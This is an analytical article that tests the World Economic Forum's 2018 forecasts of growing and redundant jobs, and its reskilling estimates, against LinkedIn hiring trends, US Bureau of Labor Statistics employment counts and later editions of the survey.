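The table shows the direction in which employers expected demand for each role to move, but not how many jobs were involved. The Forum headed it "Examples" and did not explain the order, so data entry clerks may not have been the role that employers mentioned most. Each role gets one line, regardless of its size. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2019), US employers had 3.6 million cashiers in May 2018, 174,930 data entry keyers, and 9,430 door-to-door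 sales workers and street vendors, not counting the self-employed. A 1% decline among cashiers would remove almost four times as many jobs as eliminating the entire door-to-door group.

Eight roles appear in more than one column of the report's table. Customer service workers, for example, are listed as both new and redundant because industries differ, so almost any outcome for them would fit the forecast. Demand also differs by region. Factory workers are listed as redundant, but employers in Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa expected to need more of them.

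### How much was already under way

The 2018 report also contains LinkedIn hiring data for 2013 to 2017. LinkedIn's analysts calculated each occupation's monthly share of all hires in an industry and fitted a straight line to those shares. They listed the ten occupations with the steepest rises and the ten with the steepest falls in each of eight industry groups and eight world regions.

Much of the employers' forecast extends these trends. Software engineers and marketing specialists were among the ten roles rising most steeply in all eight industry groups, and data analysts were in the top ten in seven of the eight regions. Administrative assistants were among the ten roles falling most steeply in every industry group and region. Accountants were falling in six industry groups and customer service representatives in five.

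The forecast departs from recent hiring trends for three professions on the redundant list. Drivers' share of hires had been rising steeply in three industry groups and two regions, lawyers' share in three regions, and financial analysts' share in financial services and in North America. Employers presumably had self-driving vehicles and document-reading software in mind. These predictions are more interesting than the predicted decline in secretaries, which continued a trend already visible in recent hiring.

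LinkedIn's data are an imperfect baseline. A role's share of hires can fall while the number of people in it grows, and small occupations such as AI specialists can multiply without changing the shares much. Clerks and tellers are also less likely than managers to have a LinkedIn profile.

Official statistics show a much longer decline for data entry clerks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* lists 376,970 of them in the United States, and its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* lists 211,200. More than half of the 2002 jobs were gone by the time of the Forum's 2018 survey.

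### Six roles in US employment statistics

The table below compares the forecast with US job counts for May 2018 and May 2025. The 2025 counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The table covers management, business and computing roles that the Forum listed as new or redundant, but not both, and whose titles closely match the Bureau's occupations in both years. It also includes data entry clerks, the first role in the redundant column, with a Bureau count for May 2021.

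A forecast counts as a hit if the role's share of all US jobs moved in the expected direction. Total employment grew by 7.4% between May 2018 and May 2025, so a new role had to grow by more than that, and a redundant role had to grow by less or shrink.

| Role | Forecast | Jobs in May 2018 | Jobs in May 2025 | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | New | 108,060 | 190,650 | +76% | Hit |
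| Training and development specialists | New | 291,380 | 458,300 | +57% | Hit |
| Software developers | New | 1,308,490 | 1,687,890 | +29% | Hit |
| Data entry clerks | Redundant | 174,930 | 147,170 (May 2021) | −16% | Hit |
| Financial analysts | Redundant | 306,200 | 361,980 | +18% | Miss |
| Accountants and auditors | Redundant | 1,259,930 | 1,449,500 | +15% | Miss |

Employers were right about all three new roles but about only one of the three redundant ones. Two looser matches fit the same pattern. The number of market research analysts and marketing specialists, roughly equivalent to the Forum's "sales and marketing professionals", grew by 41%. The number of buyers and purchasing agents, part of a role on the redundant list, grew by 21%.

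This comparison covers only part of the list. It leaves out drivers, lawyers and the routine jobs for which a forecast of decline was most plausible (cashiers, tellers, telemarketers and secretaries). Most of the figures run three years past the end of the forecast, and the Bureau changed its classification of occupations in between. The figures also cover employers of every size in one country, whereas the forecast concerned large firms around the world.

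The last point matters most for accountants. Their share of hires had been falling steeply in five of LinkedIn's regions, but not in North America, so the forecast may have been more accurate elsewhere. Large companies may also have cut their own accounting departments and hired accounting firms instead, which would leave the national total unchanged. In the 2018 survey, 64% of companies said they were likely to outsource some functions.

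The Forum's forecast of growth in software roles was less successful than it looks. Its full title for the role is "software and applications developers and analysts". While the number of developers grew, the number of computer programmers fell by 60% and systems analysts by 12%. The three groups together grew by 8.1%, barely more than employment as a whole. Employers probably just reclassified some programmers as developers.

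The number of data entry clerks had already fallen to 151,520 by May 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Another of the bureau's estimates, which is undated but presumably later because it lists higher wages, is 154,230. The occupation shrank as employers expected, but the decline seems to have paused after 2021.

Growth in the number of data scientists, perhaps the best-known of the new roles, cannot be measured from 2018 because the Bureau did not count them separately that year. By May 2025 it counted 262,440. Some of the largest changes were in the stable roles, which employers expected to keep their share of the workforce. The number of human resources specialists grew by 54%, and the number of petroleum engineers fell by 44%.

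### Why threatened occupations keep growing

In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined predictions of this kind, using occupations that well-known writings on automation cite as under threat. He compared their growth in 1999–2009 with their growth in 2008–2018, when AI and robotics were advancing quickly, and with the Bureau's projections for 2019–2029. If the new technology differed fundamentally from earlier computing, these occupations should have started to lose jobs faster. He found little support for a general acceleration or a break with earlier trends.

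He suggested several reasons. Automation can make a product cheaper and so increase demand for it. A warehouse may need fewer workers per parcel, for instance, while online shopping creates more warehouses. Employers can also give people new tasks when software takes over old ones. An occupational title covers many jobs, so software that prepares tax returns may not affect accountants who do other work.

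The number of tax preparers employed in the US rose 12%, from 68,090 in 2018 to 76,480 in 2025. Conversable Economist's *Technology and Job Categories in Decline* (2022), a blog post about Handel's article, mentions them among the workers whom software might replace.

Handel's employment data end before the pandemic and generative AI. His projections also depend on the Bureau's methods, and he noted that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne think those methods lag behind technology. But the article is good evidence about the period in which the surveyed employers formed their expectations. At that time, people often called an occupation doomed without checking whether it was shrinking.

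### The same roles in the 2026 survey

The December 2026 edition repeats several of the 2018 predictions. The World Economic Forum again lists AI and machine learning specialists and process automation specialists among the fastest-growing roles. Employers expect the largest losses among cashiers, stock-keeping clerks and administrative assistants, all of which were on the 2018 list of redundant roles. Telemarketers are again among the fastest-declining roles. These roles are still expected to decline eight years later, which suggests that they shrink slowly, or at least that many of these jobs lasted beyond the first forecast period.

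The outlook for software work has partly reversed since 2018, when the Forum said technology design and programming were sharply increasing in importance. Web developers and software testers are now among the fastest-declining roles, and 24% of employers expect to use programming skills less by 2032.

The new edition also includes absolute numbers, which put different jobs at the top than the growth rates do. Employers expect the largest gains among agricultural workers, followed by construction trades, nursing, and food and drink service. None of these is on the 2018 list of new roles, and the 2018 job totals excluded agriculture. Such a list can miss large gains, as in the US, where the number of registered nurses grew from just under 3 million in 2018 to about 3.4 million in 2025, roughly five times the gain in information security analysts.

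### How many employees needed training

Employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum in 2018 estimated that 54% of all employees would need "significant" reskilling and upskilling by 2022. The figure combines training for a different role (reskilling), such as a cashier becoming a nurse, with training to keep up with a changing role (upskilling), such as an accountant learning a new program.

The Forum broke the estimate down by length of training:

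| Training needed by 2022 | Share of all employees |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Less than 1 month | 13% |
| 1–3 months | 12% |
| 3–6 months | 10% |
| 6–12 months | 9% |
| More than 1 year | 10% |

The report's breakdown of the 54% of employees who would need training is misleading. It says that "of these", about 35% would need up to six months, 9% would need six to 12 months, and 10% more than a year. These figures add up to 54%, so they must be shares of all employees. Among those who would need training, 65% would need up to six months, 17% six to 12 months and 19% more than a year.

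"Significant" also overstates the training required for some of the 54%, since nearly a quarter of them were expected to need less than a month. If significant training means more than three months, the figure drops to 29% of employees.

The World Economic Forum's *5 things to know about the future of jobs* gives an average of 101 days of training per employee. The 2018 report gives averages by country, from 83 days in Switzerland to 105 in France, and describes them as the time needed to retrain "affected workers". That description cannot be right if the Forum counted calendar days, because employees who needed training would average at least four months, or about 122 days, even if each needed only the minimum for their group in the table. Either the 101 days are an average over all employees, including the 46% who needed no training, or they are working days. The Forum also did not specify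 whether a month of training means a month away from work or a month of evening classes, which would greatly affect the cost.

Employers in every industry expected at least half of their workforce to need some training. The share was highest in aviation, travel and tourism, at 68%, including 18% who would need more than a year.

The Forum also measures skills stability, the percentage of a job's core skills that employers expect to stay the same. The average was 58% for 2018 to 2022, so employers expected 42% of core skills to change in four years. In the 2025 edition they expected 39% to change, and in the latest edition 40%, both over five years. The Forum concludes that the pace of change has levelled off. That may be true, but employers have no obvious way to count the skills in a job, so these figures may be as vague as their estimates of machines' working hours.

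### What "need" means when the employer decides

Both estimates reflect what employers thought they would need from their workers, which can be quite different from what the workers themselves need. If a bank plans to close a branch and dismiss its tellers, the tellers may need a year of training to find comparable work, even though the bank doesn't need them to learn anything. The survey does not show how employers classified such workers. An employer can also easily report that half its staff need new skills, because the answer doesn't commit it to paying for a course.

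Companies were more willing to pay for some employees' training than others'. The World Economic Forum found that 54% of companies intended to focus training on employees in key roles, 53% on frontline employees who would use new technology, and 41% on high performers. Only 33% would give priority to employees in the roles most at risk. The Forum concluded that the people who most needed training were the least likely to get it.

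These are shares of companies, so they do not mean that a third of at-risk workers would be trained. But they fit what companies wanted from training. When asked how they would judge its success, 90% named higher productivity, and far fewer named moving people out of disrupted jobs. As alternatives, 84% were likely to hire permanent staff who already had the skills, 65% expected existing employees to learn them on the job, and 46% were likely to dismiss people who lacked them.

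Research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supports the Forum's concern. As the Forum summarised it, only about 30% of employees in the jobs most exposed to automation had received any training in the previous 12 months. They were less than a third as likely as workers in less exposed jobs to have had on-the-job training or distance learning. The research predates the forecast period, so it shows companies' starting point rather than what they did by 2022.

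A count of people trained by 2022 could show whether companies had met the need they described, but not whether the report was right that 54% of employees would need significant retraining by then. Some employees take courses they don't need, and others manage without training they do need. To test the estimate, one would have to find out how many untrained employees could no longer do their jobs properly.

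### The later estimates

The estimated need has grown since 2018. In the 2025 edition of the survey, employers expected 59 in 100 workers to need training, and in the 2027 edition they expected 64 in 100. The longer forecast period may explain part of the rise since 2018, because more people will need training over five years than over four. But it does not explain the increase between the two latest editions, which both cover five years.

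The newer editions of the World Economic Forum's survey also separate the workers whom employers expect to train from those they don't. In the latest edition, 64 of every 100 workers need training. Employers expect to upskill 31 of them in their current roles and to reskill and redeploy 19, while the other 14 are unlikely to receive the training they need. In the 2025 edition, 59 needed training and 11 were unlikely to receive it. The number whom employers expect to train rose from 48 to 50 between the two editions, but the number who need training rose faster, so the share of those in need who are unlikely to receive it increased from 19% to 22%.

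Training may not be enough for people in shrinking roles. In 2018 the Forum noted that cashiers and sales assistants made up 45% of employment in the consumer industry and that comparatively few of them had advanced education. It suggested that displaced workers look for openings in other industries. The latest edition maps such moves for the first time. Employers also expect 44% of the roles most similar to a declining one to shrink, so many of the easiest moves lead to another declining role. About six in ten routes from a declining role to a growing one require switching to a different job family.

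*1 in 7 workers at risk despite 89m net jobs gain* (Tilo, 2026) reports that half of employers plan to move staff from declining to growing roles and 59% plan to redesign jobs. Employers appear more interested in at-risk workers than in 2018, when a third of companies gave them priority for training, but the survey questions differ. A company planning to move only a handful of people would also count towards the 50%.
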